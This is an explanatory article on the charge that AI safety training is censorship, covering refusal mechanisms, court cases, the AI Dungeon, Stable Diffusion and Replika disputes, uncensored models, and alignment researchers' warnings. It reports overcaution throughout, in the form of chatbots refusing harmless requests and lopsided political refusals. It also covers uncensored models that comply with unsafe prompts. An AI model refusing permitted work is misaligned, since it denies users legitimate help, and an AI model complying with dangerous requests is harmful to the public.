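# Safety Training Called Censorship: Origins, Public Opinion and Political Effects

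## What is safety training, and what would make it censorship?

Safety training is the part of an AI model's training that teaches it which requests to decline and how to handle sensitive ones. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A chatbot trained this way will usually explain how vaccines work, decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and answer a question about abortion with some care. Since 2021 a growing number of users, commentators and politicians have called this censorship, and since 2025 the accusation has shaped policy in the United States. Defenders mostly answer that a company is free to decide what its product says.

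The two sides often argue about different things because refusals can arise at several stages of building a model, and "safety", "alignment" and "censorship" each have more than one meaning.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, including websites, books, forums and computer code. They train the model to predict the next word until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The result, called a base model, hasn't yet been trained to be polite or to follow rules about what it should say. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. It will also reproduce whatever abuse or political slant is in its training text.

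Partly for that reason, developers select the text first. They commonly remove toxic language, pornography and some copyrighted material, but disclose little about how they choose. *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay by Wang and Göksel for the technology newsletter Reboot, points out that even companies that let anyone download their models describe this step vaguely. Meta refers only to "a variety of Meta safety standards".

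The next step is fine-tuning, a much smaller round of training on example conversations. People write good answers, some of which are refusals, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and human raters choose the best. Developers use these ratings to train a scoring program, then adjust the model until its answers score well. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, an AI model does part of the rating by checking answers against a written set of principles. Written rules of behaviour can also guide the people who write and rate answers.

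The training makes some answers more probable and others less, rather than giving the model a list of banned topics to look up. A model may therefore refuse a request once and grant it the next time, and a change of wording can change the result, as in Wang and Göksel's example of a would-be burglar who claims to be the landlord.

Because trained refusals are unreliable in this way, companies add controls outside the model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message. Wang and Göksel report that in the months before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI used its system prompt to instruct ChatGPT to refuse general requests about US voting procedures, including how to register. Another control is a filter, separate software that reads the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks it if it contains a certain keyword or if a classifier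 (a program that sorts text into categories) flags it.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model expresses disapproval but still helps. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process.

### One request, layer by layer

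A team at Ghent University asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Among the replies that Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, print is one from the Chinese company DeepSeek's model about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017. The model apologised, said it could not answer, and described itself as an assistant made "to be helpful and harmless". A reply like that could originate in any of these places:

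- The training text. If the developer removed pages about Liu, or a state censor had got to them first, the model has little to report. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when the question comes in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Nobody at those companies need have decided anything.
- The example answers. A set of conversations in which the assistant politely declines questions about dissidents would teach the model to decline this one too, even if Liu's name never came up.
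- The ratings. Raters who reward unprovocative answers could produce a model that describes Liu as a literary critic and leaves out the prison sentence.
- The written rules. Chinese regulations require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and a company could turn that into instructions for its raters.
- The system prompt. One added line could tell the model to change the subject, with no retraining at all.
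- A filter. The question might never reach the model, or software might discard a perfectly good answer and show an error message in its place.

Noels and colleagues try to infer the cause of a refusal from its wording. They attribute error messages and sentences that recur word for word to filters, and all other refusals to fine-tuning. By this method, DeepSeek's reply came from fine-tuning, since the team found recurring stock sentences only in two Russian models and, rarely, in one from the Chinese firm Baidu. But the reply sounds much like a stock sentence, and the team concedes that its cut-off between the two kinds may leave some cases ambiguous. They also don't try to establish intent, which they say is often impossible. An outsider can see that a model refused, but usually can't tell who decided that it should, or whether anyone did.

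### What "safety" and "alignment" refer to

Companies use "safety" for at least three aims. The first is to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. The second is to keep offensive or biased content out of answers, including slurs, harassment, stereotypes and sexual material. The third is to avoid being sued.

Concern about liability may explain some refusals that look political. A US law, Section 230, makes it hard to hold platforms liable for what their users post. Wang and Göksel observe that AI companies have argued in copyright disputes that they produce content rather than host it, which weakens their claim to that protection and gives them a reason to refuse too much. They note that Instagram carries guides to lock-picking, while ChatGPT, at the time they wrote, would refuse to provide one.

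AI companies face a real threat of lawsuits over what their models say about people. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, proceed with a defamation suit against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, and that Google engineered the bias deliberately. A company's cheapest protection against the next such suit is a model that declines to discuss controversial living people. A user who wanted to read about a politician might well suspect censorship, even though the company's lawyers would call the refusal caution.

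The censorship charge fits some of these aims better than others. Declining to help someone culture a pathogen doesn't suppress a political view. But a rule against offensive content requires someone to decide what is offensive, and people's judgments about that often follow their politics.

The wording of a refusal also does not reveal which aim produced it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the reasons the models gave for refusing. Most models called the request wrong more often than they cited their company's rules. This is unsurprising for harmful requests, but it suggests that a model may give users a moral reason even when the refusal comes from a legal department's rule.

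"Alignment" has a narrower technical meaning than it does in the public argument. It is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its designers intend, whatever that is. In this sense, a model is aligned if it answers every question because its developers wanted that, or if it praises a ruling party because a ministry wanted that. A model that deceives its developers to pursue another goal is misaligned, even if its language is inoffensive. The two meanings are easy to confuse because developers use the same techniques, especially human feedback, to make models follow intentions and to make them refuse requests. Alignment research can therefore make censorship easier, as better printing presses made propaganda easier, but it is not itself censorship.

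### What people mean by censorship

Under the narrowest definition of censorship, only a state can censor. Barthold (2026) largely uses this definition in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, and sees the danger as a government that dictates what models may or must say. The paper also applies the reasoning of *Smith v. California* (1959) to AI companies. In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a local law that made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, whether or not they knew its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock fewer books under such a law, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. Similarly, if fear of liability leads a company to train its model to refuse lawful requests, the state is partly responsible for those refusals, and some of them may count as censorship even for people who reserve the word for governments.

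A wider meaning of censorship covers the actions of any powerful body. Wang and Göksel apply the word to any deliberate move by a government or a company to keep particular content out of an information system, and add that it is not always objectionable. By this definition, blocking bomb-making instructions is censorship that most people would approve of. This usage is coherent, but in politics calling something "censorship" nearly always implies that it is wrong, and a listener who accepts the broad definition can come to accept that judgment without noticing.

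Researchers who want to measure censorship tend to count refusals on political subjects. Yadav and colleagues extracted the topics of politically sensitive prompts and asked models about each one, "Can you answer questions about [topic]?" Because this question contains no harmful request, they treat a refusal to answer it as censorship. That inference is reasonable, but a refusal can have other causes. Noels and colleagues read through refusals in their own data and found that in some of them, the model had responded that it did not know the person.

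Noels and colleagues also distinguish hard censorship, which is open refusal, from soft censorship, which is omission or slanted framing, as when a model describes Joseph Stalin and leaves out the accusations of genocide. Studies that count only refusals miss soft censorship. It is also harder for users to detect, because they get an answer and have no reason to look for what is missing. Measuring it is harder too, because someone must first decide what a full answer would contain. When at least 80% of the models mentioned a given crime or achievement, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. Most of the models were Western, so this method may overstate omissions by the others, and models that write short answers omit more of everything.

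### The case for the charge and the case against

Wang and Göksel base their case on the power of the companies and governments that control AI models and their users. They argue that people discussing AI risk overlook this power and focus on models that might become too powerful and users who might misuse them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few firms decide what answers a very large public can read. Those firms disclose little about their data filters and keep most system prompts private, and outsiders cannot afford to check their claims by retraining a model. The firms' choices also affect other products that run on their models. Developers train new models partly on text that older ones generated, so suppression in one generation can pass to the next.

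They fear different abuses from the ones conservatives complain of. Writing early in Donald Trump's second term, they imagine a chatbot that refuses to help with abortion care on the grounds that the request is illegal. They argue that whoever gains control of safety training can use it this way, and that the word "alignment" makes this power sound harmless.

Their main claim, that all alignment is censorship, is too broad even by their own definition. Much of the training after the first stage teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing it. This suppresses nothing, and they accept that the model would be useless without it. This objection doesn't affect their complaint that the choices are concentrated and opaque.

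Barthold argues the opposite, comparing an AI company that selects training data, sets objectives and shapes guardrails to an editor choosing what a newspaper prints or an organiser deciding who marches in a parade. The Supreme Court has protected both the editor's and the organiser's decisions from government interference. One can add that a chatbot that declines to write a paragraph does not silence someone who has spoken, as a social media platform does when it deletes a post. The user can still write the paragraph or try a competitor.

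This defence is stronger when the user wants information from the company's product than when the user is using the model as a writing tool. Someone who asks for help with a petition and gets a refusal or a weakened text is a speaker, and the company has got in the way. The digital rights group EFF similarly argues that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its users as well as those of its creators. The freedom to go elsewhere also depends on competitors setting different limits. Noels and colleagues found that models differ considerably, and they recommend encouraging a wider variety of models over strict regulation.

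Barthold's first legal ground is Americans' right to receive information from any source, including foreign propaganda. Wang and Göksel worry about the same access, but they and Barthold disagree about who threatens it. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a reader has no constitutional complaint against a company whose model refuses their request.

### Where US courts stand

If a model's output is protected speech, the government will struggle to order a company to add or remove refusals. Courts had given no definitive guidance on this by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*.

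In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority described a social media company's curation of its feed as protected editorial activity. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that holds when an AI system, not a person, makes the selection. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, relied on that question in May 2025, when the mother of a boy who had killed himself was suing the chatbot company Character Technologies. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. Tech Justice Law, which brought the suit, reads the order as a finding that such output is unprotected. Dobson Santiago gives a more careful reading in *The Listener's First Amendment*, that the judge expressly left the question open and the January 2026 settlement kept it from an appeals court.

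Courts have so far ruled in defamation cases without resolving the problem. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds after ChatGPT had falsely named a radio host as an embezzler. The Delaware judge in Starbuck's suit also relied on ordinary precedents and put off the novel issues. OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The eventual answer may well differ for different parts of a chatbot's development. At a congressional briefing in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that some of what developers do to build a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not (NetCaucus, 2026).

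## Who first called safety training censorship?

The charge of censorship began among hobbyists who used AI to write stories, make pictures or keep them company. Between 2021 and 2023, they protested against a filter, then a cleaned-up set of training images, and then the refusals that OpenAI had trained into ChatGPT. They called all three censorship, and most of their complaints had little to do with left-right politics.

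### AI Dungeon, April 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a model OpenAI sold as a commercial service. OpenAI made most customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Players soon found that the game wrote sex scenes fluently, sometimes when they had not asked for them.

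In the spring of 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, its chief executive. Latitude gives a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, saying that it learned of such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy and told Latitude either to write its own filter in a very short time or to adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off, so it rushed out its own filter.

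Latitude switched on the filter, unannounced, on April 26. Utah Business reported that players began to see a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and guessed at the reason. The next day, Latitude explained that it wanted to stop sexual or suggestive content involving minors. In a statement quoted by Screen Rant (2021), the company promised both "freedom of thought and expression" and "zero tolerance" for that material.

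The filter was bad at telling the difference. It gave one player a warning for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot reported that a player got in trouble over a rude question about a British boy in a green jacket. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how the filter stopped a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle at a swear word, and kept a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye before work. Players also posted scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

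Many players objected more to Latitude's staff reading flagged stories, including private ones, than to the filter itself. Staff stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, but otherwise they might go through the player's other stories too. That same week, a security researcher revealed a flaw that had left every story in the game open to outsiders. The researcher had downloaded several hundred thousand stories, and 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained sexually explicit words.

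None of the players reporters quoted defended the material the filter targeted. One wrote on the game's chat server that almost everyone might be fine with a ban on underage content, but objected to the "creeping nature of such censorship", which the player expected the company to extend "arbitrarily" over time. Another, who had been using the game to work through childhood sexual abuse, compared the review of private stories to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom.

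Players also objected to being blamed for text the model wrote, a complaint that critics of later chatbots seldom make. The model writes much of the text in AI Dungeon, but *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) observes that Latitude's policy put all the responsibility on the player. Some players were flagged for passages that the model had produced almost unprompted. Latitude eventually acknowledged that it had fine-tuned the model on stories containing unsafe material, that OpenAI's base model contained more of it, and that it had banned some people for content they didn't write.

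The fear that the rules would keep widening did not come true in this game, probably because players protested so strongly. The app's rating on Google's store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. Utah Business reported that the chat server of NovelAI, a new competitor built on a model outside OpenAI's control, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days. By mid-August Latitude and OpenAI had agreed on a compromise. According to Techdirt, when a prompt set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would pass it to its own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude ended the manual review of stories that month.

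### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the first months of ChatGPT

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with open weights, so anyone could download and alter it. The company included a filter for explicit pictures, but users could turn it off. The training images contained pornography and some child sexual abuse material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the model became the dominant tool for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

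For version 2.0, that November, Stability AI removed adult images from the training data. A user can't switch off a gap in what a model has learned, though someone with the skill can train the model further to fill it. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason, presumably because a model that has learned from both children and pornography can combine them. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he told users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for explicit material.)

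Creative Bloq collected complaints from furious users about a "limited/censored model" and about "forcing puritan values onto everyone". A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that was building its own model for explicit images, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything.

Fortune (2022) reported that the new version was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Some of the anger came from critics who wrongly suspected that Stability AI had deleted those celebrities and artists. Mostaque replied that the company had replaced the component that connects words with pictures, and that the new component's training data included fewer artists and celebrities. As with DeepSeek's answer about Liu Xiaobo, users had to guess why the model would no longer do certain things.

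Users who complained about the filter were also right that it made good pictures of people harder to get, clothed or not. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data. "We listened to our users," the company wrote, and it loosened the filter while still excluding adult content.

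Kamachee and colleagues think that the company later gave in completely and trained its next big model, SDXL, released in July 2023, on explicit images again. Stability AI did not disclose what was in that training data, so they infer this from how people used the model. They searched for three explicit terms on Civitai, a site where people share image models and pictures, and found 128 results for the 2.x models, at least 179,345 for the 1.x models and more than 300,000 for SDXL. They allow that changes in design or in users' tastes may explain part of the gap. But one Reddit user described 2.x as "abandoned" because it was so unpopular with people who wanted such pictures. If they are right about SDXL, the protest helped to undo a safeguard that had worked, and this harmed people who took no part in the argument. Most non-consensual explicit images depict women and girls.

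The complaint reached safety training in the strict sense with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the same month as Stable Diffusion 2.0. The training data of WizardLM, a small open model whose developers built their examples from ChatGPT's answers, includes a typical early over-refusal. The prompt is a word puzzle in which a spy must hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. ChatGPT declined to assist in "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". Many developers of open models took examples from ChatGPT in this way, so their models also learned its refusals, including mistaken ones like this.

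Commentators on the American right were soon calling ChatGPT "woke", but on the forums much of the argument was still about sex and companionship. In 2023, the companion app Replika removed its "erotic role play" feature after Italy's data protection authority banned the app. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes a study of Reddit posts by Replika users, in which a researcher named Rocha found people calling their chatbots "lobotomized". Corporate-sounding scripts now interrupted conversations when a user typed a trigger word, and users mourned what felt like a change in their chatbot's personality. Because a regulator was involved, this case comes closer to state censorship than the others do.

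The pattern still appears in Reddit posts about romance with AI. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of such posts, quotes a user who asks whether the company has tightened the filter, because a scene that worked last month no longer does. Such users often recommend platforms with looser moderation to one another. Yet many people in the same study complain that their chatbot makes uninvited sexual advances. A company that loosens its limits can expect more of these complaints.

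### The argument for uncensored models

Some users stopped asking companies for fewer refusals and made their own "uncensored" models, which are freely downloadable models altered or trained to rarely refuse. Eric Hartford, a developer who published several early ones in 2023, explained the reasons for making them in an essay that people in this movement still echo.

Hartford begins *Uncensored Models* by conceding that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a popular chatbot on a public website to resist dangerous questions, such as those about bombs and methamphetamine. He considers OpenAI's alignment pretty good for general purposes, but he objects to having the same limits everywhere.

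He argues that ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and has a liberal bias, which open models inherit. He believes Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. He adds that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. He also argues from ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." In his view, a model running on someone's own machine should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does.

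The claim that every group deserves its own model is an argument for letting each group choose what its model refuses. A model for devout Christians or Muslims would presumably decline many requests. Hartford answers that someone still has to supply a model without built-in values, because a group can't easily add its own to one that already has OpenAI's. He calls the goal of letting groups add their own values "composable alignment".

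The ownership argument is a good reply to Barthold's comparison of AI companies to newspaper editors. An editor decides what goes into the paper, but a company has no similar claim over a model that someone has downloaded. The argument is much weaker when applied to the worst harms. Hartford likens models to knives and lighters and holds users responsible for what they do with them, which is reasonable when the damage is on the scale of a knife. But a pathogen would spread just as far if its maker had used a private computer.

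Hartford wanted his models to be free of bias as well as refusals. A reader commenting on the essay asked how he would recognise bias, and whether he would just be giving the model his own bias in some other direction. A refusal is easy to spot, but someone has to judge whether an answer is slanted, and Hartford would then be making the kind of judgement he criticises OpenAI for making.

The number of uncensored models grew quickly. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for names and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored". By September 2025 there were 8,608 matching repositories (a repository usually holds one model) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total. He also sorted about 7,700 of them by date and by the model they derived from. About 3,100 had appeared since March 2025, compared with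 4,600 before then. The share derived from Qwen, a Chinese family of models, rose from 17% to 32%, while the share derived from Meta's Llama fell from 66% to 45%.

These figures are rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models that still had their refusals, and the search would miss any uncensored model whose name contained none of the terms. One person can also download a model many times. The total is modest for a site with over two million models, where a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads. Models from just 20 accounts received 86% of the downloads. Most of the models that Sokhansanj tested did behave as labelled. The published version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives results for 20 of them, which complied with 50 unsafe prompts 80% of the time, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

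According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models of one common uncensored type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Nobody knows much about how people use them, because the models run on private computers. Reporters and researchers have found pornography, advice on scam calls and a post in a pro-ISIS chat room by someone who claimed to have researched explosives. They have also found uses in cybersecurity and police work. Members of the US House attended a demonstration in April 2026, after which Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said it was "frightening" how readily available such software was.

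Meanwhile, the argument for these models has become more about power. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making them, told the US public radio network NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. His worry is closer to Wang and Göksel's than to that of Hartford, who wanted a computer that obeyed its owner.

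### Warnings from the alignment field

Some people who work on alignment, or follow it closely, saw these complaints as a danger to the field. A contributor to the EA Forum gave the earliest detailed warning in September 2022, before the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and ChatGPT. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that devotes much of its attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

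The contributor called visible content blocks "safety theater", arguing that companies block prompts mainly to protect themselves from liability and then present this as safety. In this view, the public overestimates how safe the model is, because it can still produce the bad output. The contributor considered it worse that people who see these blocks labeled "AI safety" learn to dismiss everyone who uses the phrase, including researchers trying to prevent human extinction. The contributor cited a handful of tweets as evidence that people were learning to do this.

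The post also advised companies to admit when liability was the reason for a restriction. If they had to exclude some content, it recommended removing it from the training data, on the grounds that people resent this less than a direct refusal. Two months later, Stability AI removed adult images from its training data, and its users were still outraged.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, replied with a more political version, which he admitted might be hyperbolic. He said tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians already believed that big technology companies censored in favour of the left, and would come to see AI safety as a way to automate partisan censorship. He therefore thought researchers concerned with extinction should stay away from efforts to suppress offensive content. The original contributor disagreed about the politics, saying that people on the left were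 just as angry when filters blocked sex education or gay and transgender topics, and that everyone had different triggers.

Another commenter doubted the idea, arguing that the quarrel between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias was old, went far beyond content filters, and had much louder participants than a few anonymous tweeters. People who enjoyed image generators knew the tools could do harm and had decided the benefits were worth it, so the commenter saw no reason a blocked prompt would change their minds about anything.

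In December 2022 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, made the warning more specific. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10–20%. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to train extremely cautious and inoffensive systems, and that this would cause a "backlash against the idea of AI alignment itself". If companies presented these systems as alignment's great successes, people annoyed by the systems might think alignment just meant "making AI systems inoffensive". He wanted to keep the technical problem separate from decisions about what a chatbot should say, and as a researcher he took no side on those decisions. He also thought complaints about censorship by AI were overstated at the time.

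Readers disagreed about how likely this was. One believed it had already begun, and knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train image models because of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Another expected no backlash as long as customers could find a model that suited them, and expected trouble only if a few large companies supplied all the good ones. Christiano answered that people get upset about things that never affect them. Later events partly support his answer. By 2025 anyone with a decent computer could choose from thousands of uncensored models, yet the censorship charge had become government policy. Most people, however, still used one of a few big chatbots.

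Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed about the backlash but not about the separation. He argued that work on present-day problems such as biased systems, recommender algorithms and abusive image generators matters in itself and also produces tools and laws that can be reused when the stakes are higher. Self-driving cars, for example, need reliable ways to detect that something is wrong, and so will more dangerous systems. Casper later did this kind of work himself as co-lead author of the study of Stable Diffusion and deepfakes.

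He also thought Christiano was wrong about the main source of hostility. He wrote that it was "overwhelmingly clear" that the bigger danger to alignment's reputation came from its own researchers, who alienated people who should have been allies by ignoring present-day harms. He offered little evidence beyond some recent conversations. A commenter argued, to the contrary, that the people who most need persuading are those who build AI. Many of them, the commenter wrote, regard campaigners against bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so alignment researchers should distinguish themselves from those campaigners.

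### How to test the prediction

Christiano wrote only that a backlash "could" happen, and gave no date. In his prediction, people frustrated by cautious chatbots would come to believe that alignment means making AI inoffensive, and would then turn against alignment in general, including work to prevent a catastrophe.

Signs of the first step came almost immediately. A commenter on Christiano's post complained that alignment had quietly turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT. Hartford also uses "alignment" to mean the refusals themselves. The second step is harder to find in these years. Hartford wanted an alignment that users could choose. AI Dungeon's players blamed Latitude and OpenAI, and the people who missed the old Stable Diffusion blamed Stability AI.

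A fair test of the second step would compare people who have met refusals, or heard them called censorship, with people who haven't but who have similar politics and views of technology. If Christiano was right, the first group should be less willing to support alignment research, or laws against severe harms from the most capable models, even when these don't limit what a chatbot may say. If the first group resents refusals but supports such measures as much as the second does, he was wrong. Opposition to a law because of its cost, or for fear that it would help China, isn't evidence either way.

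The other views from 2022 imply different results:

- On Miller's account, support should fall mostly among conservatives, libertarians and centrists. The EA Forum contributor would expect it to fall on the left as well.
- The commenter who doubted the whole idea would expect no measurable change.
- If Casper was right, the fiercest critics of alignment research should be people who work on AI's present-day harms, and their main complaint should be neglect.

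## How did the complaint become a party-political claim?

The players who protested against AI Dungeon mostly wanted their stories back. Conservatives were already in a larger dispute over who controls speech online when ChatGPT was released. Three years after the AI Dungeon protests, the Republican Party's platform for the 2024 election promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

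### The fight over social media

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On December 2, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, journalists began publishing internal company documents that Musk had given them. These "Twitter Files" showed that federal officials had often contacted Twitter about posts that worried them. In March 2023 one of the journalists, Michael Shellenberger, told a House subcommittee that the United States had a "censorship-industrial complex". He meant a network of agencies, universities, non-profits and technology companies that he believed worked together to suppress speech.

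He spoke to the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which Republicans set up that January under Jim Jordan of Ohio. The subcommittee used Shellenberger's phrase as the title of a report in May 2024. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), White House officials had coerced Facebook, Google and Amazon into censoring posts, videos and books. The House Committee on Small Business (2024) also used the phrase in a title that September.

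Jordan's subcommittee had obtained company correspondence, including an internal Amazon email in which staff asked whether the administration wanted the company to remove books or cared more about search results. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such pressure was legal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it dismissed a suit over similar contacts because the plaintiffs couldn't trace the platforms' decisions to the officials. But the contacts had happened, and Republicans had reason to ask about them.

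When ChatGPT began to refuse requests, conservatives already had a name for this, "censorship", and a committee that could issue subpoenas.

### "ChatGPT Goes Woke"

In January 2023 a writer for the conservative magazine National Review saw a tweet about ChatGPT's refusal to tell a certain story and spent an evening testing it. "Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice, and conservatives now use it as an insult for progressive politics. National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke* gives the prompts:

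- A story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020. ChatGPT refused, under the heading "False Election Narrative Prohibited". It did write one in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump.
- A story about the coronavirus vaccine having negative side effects. It refused this as misinformation.
- A story about how Stacey Abrams, a Democrat, lost the 2018 election for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression. It wrote this at length, though it refused one in which voter fraud decided Trump's defeat.
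- A story about how Joe Biden is corrupt. It refused, partly on the grounds that Biden is a public figure. It then wrote one about how Trump is corrupt.

The writer conceded that some of the refused ideas were false but complained of a double standard. The writer also linked the refusals to the older quarrel over other platforms, saying that their "crackdowns on 'misinformation'" were now apparently a feature of ChatGPT too.

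This was a weak measurement. The writer seems to have tried most prompts only once, and trained refusals vary from one attempt to the next. Some of the paired prompts also weren't comparable. In early 2023, a story about Trump winning in 2020 resembled a false claim that many people believed, while nobody was likely to mistake a story about Clinton winning for news. The corruption prompts are the best evidence because they differ only in the name, and being a "public figure" doesn't justify protecting one president and not the other.

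Other conservatives then asked ChatGPT their own questions and posted the answers. Guynn (2023) described the most widely shared examples in the USA Today article *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Trump's "positive attributes" but called Biden "a leader with a heart so true". It also refused to use a racial slur to avert an imaginary nuclear apocalypse. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw the attempts to make it say something offensive as playful, but he worried that a chatbot might replace Google and Wikipedia as the place where people look things up. He agreed that no AI system could be politically neutral, but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected".

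OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted "shortcomings around bias" and promised more neutral defaults and more freedom for users to adjust them. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that the company had trained ChatGPT to sidestep political topics and to take care over marginalised groups. OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after it posted racial slurs. This commercial motive would produce a lopsided model, without anyone intending to help a party, if the company's staff thought of only some groups as vulnerable.

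Commentators on the left mostly dismissed the complaint. In a follow-up article, National Review (2023) quoted Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, as saying "it's not that ChatGPT is left-wing, it's that you are wrong." Vice replied that all AI systems carry biases and that this was far from the most dangerous one. Gaumond and Wittes (2023) made the opposite complaint in *It Was Smart for an AI*. They tested ChatGPT's assurance that it wouldn't write offensive content and found that it kept producing bigoted material. Both complaints could be true of the same model, since refusals that depend on wording will block some harmless requests and allow some offensive ones.

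Not everyone published on the right accepted the label. In July 2023 the conservative journal The American Mind ran *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023), a sceptical essay by a self-described friendly critic of the right who did not dismiss complaints of left-wing bias out of hand.

### Musk and the argument about lying

Musk had made the accusation before National Review did. In December 2022 Altman complained on Twitter about people who coaxed ChatGPT into giving racist and sexist answers and then took offence. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, replied on December 16 that it was "deadly" to train AI to be woke, which he equated with training it to lie.

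Musk was making a claim about safety, which differs from the complaint that a chatbot is unfair to Trump. He argued that developers who train a model to prefer an acceptable answer over a true one are teaching it to deceive, and that a powerful machine that deceives people is dangerous. He repeated the point in a Fox News interview in April 2023. TheWrap reported that he called political correctness "simply another way of saying untruthful things" and described training an AI to be deceptive as a path to dystopia.

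The argument has some force against a model that gives false or slanted answers. It is much weaker against refusals, which most people were posting. A chatbot that declines to write a poem about Trump hasn't told the user anything false unless it makes up a reason for declining.

Musk also had a commercial interest. In late February 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that he was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT. Experts told TIME that the idea of a venture against "woke AI" was "ludicrous". In the Fox interview Musk announced "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth seeking AI". His company, xAI, released its chatbot, Grok, that November.

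Yet Musk, the most famous critic of "woke AI", was also one of the most famous people asking for more caution about AI that spring. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) noted that he had called for a halt to AI development only weeks before announcing the chatbot. This counts against Paul Christiano's prediction that annoyance with cautious chatbots would turn people against work to prevent a catastrophe, although Musk also stood to gain from a pause because he was behind his competitors.

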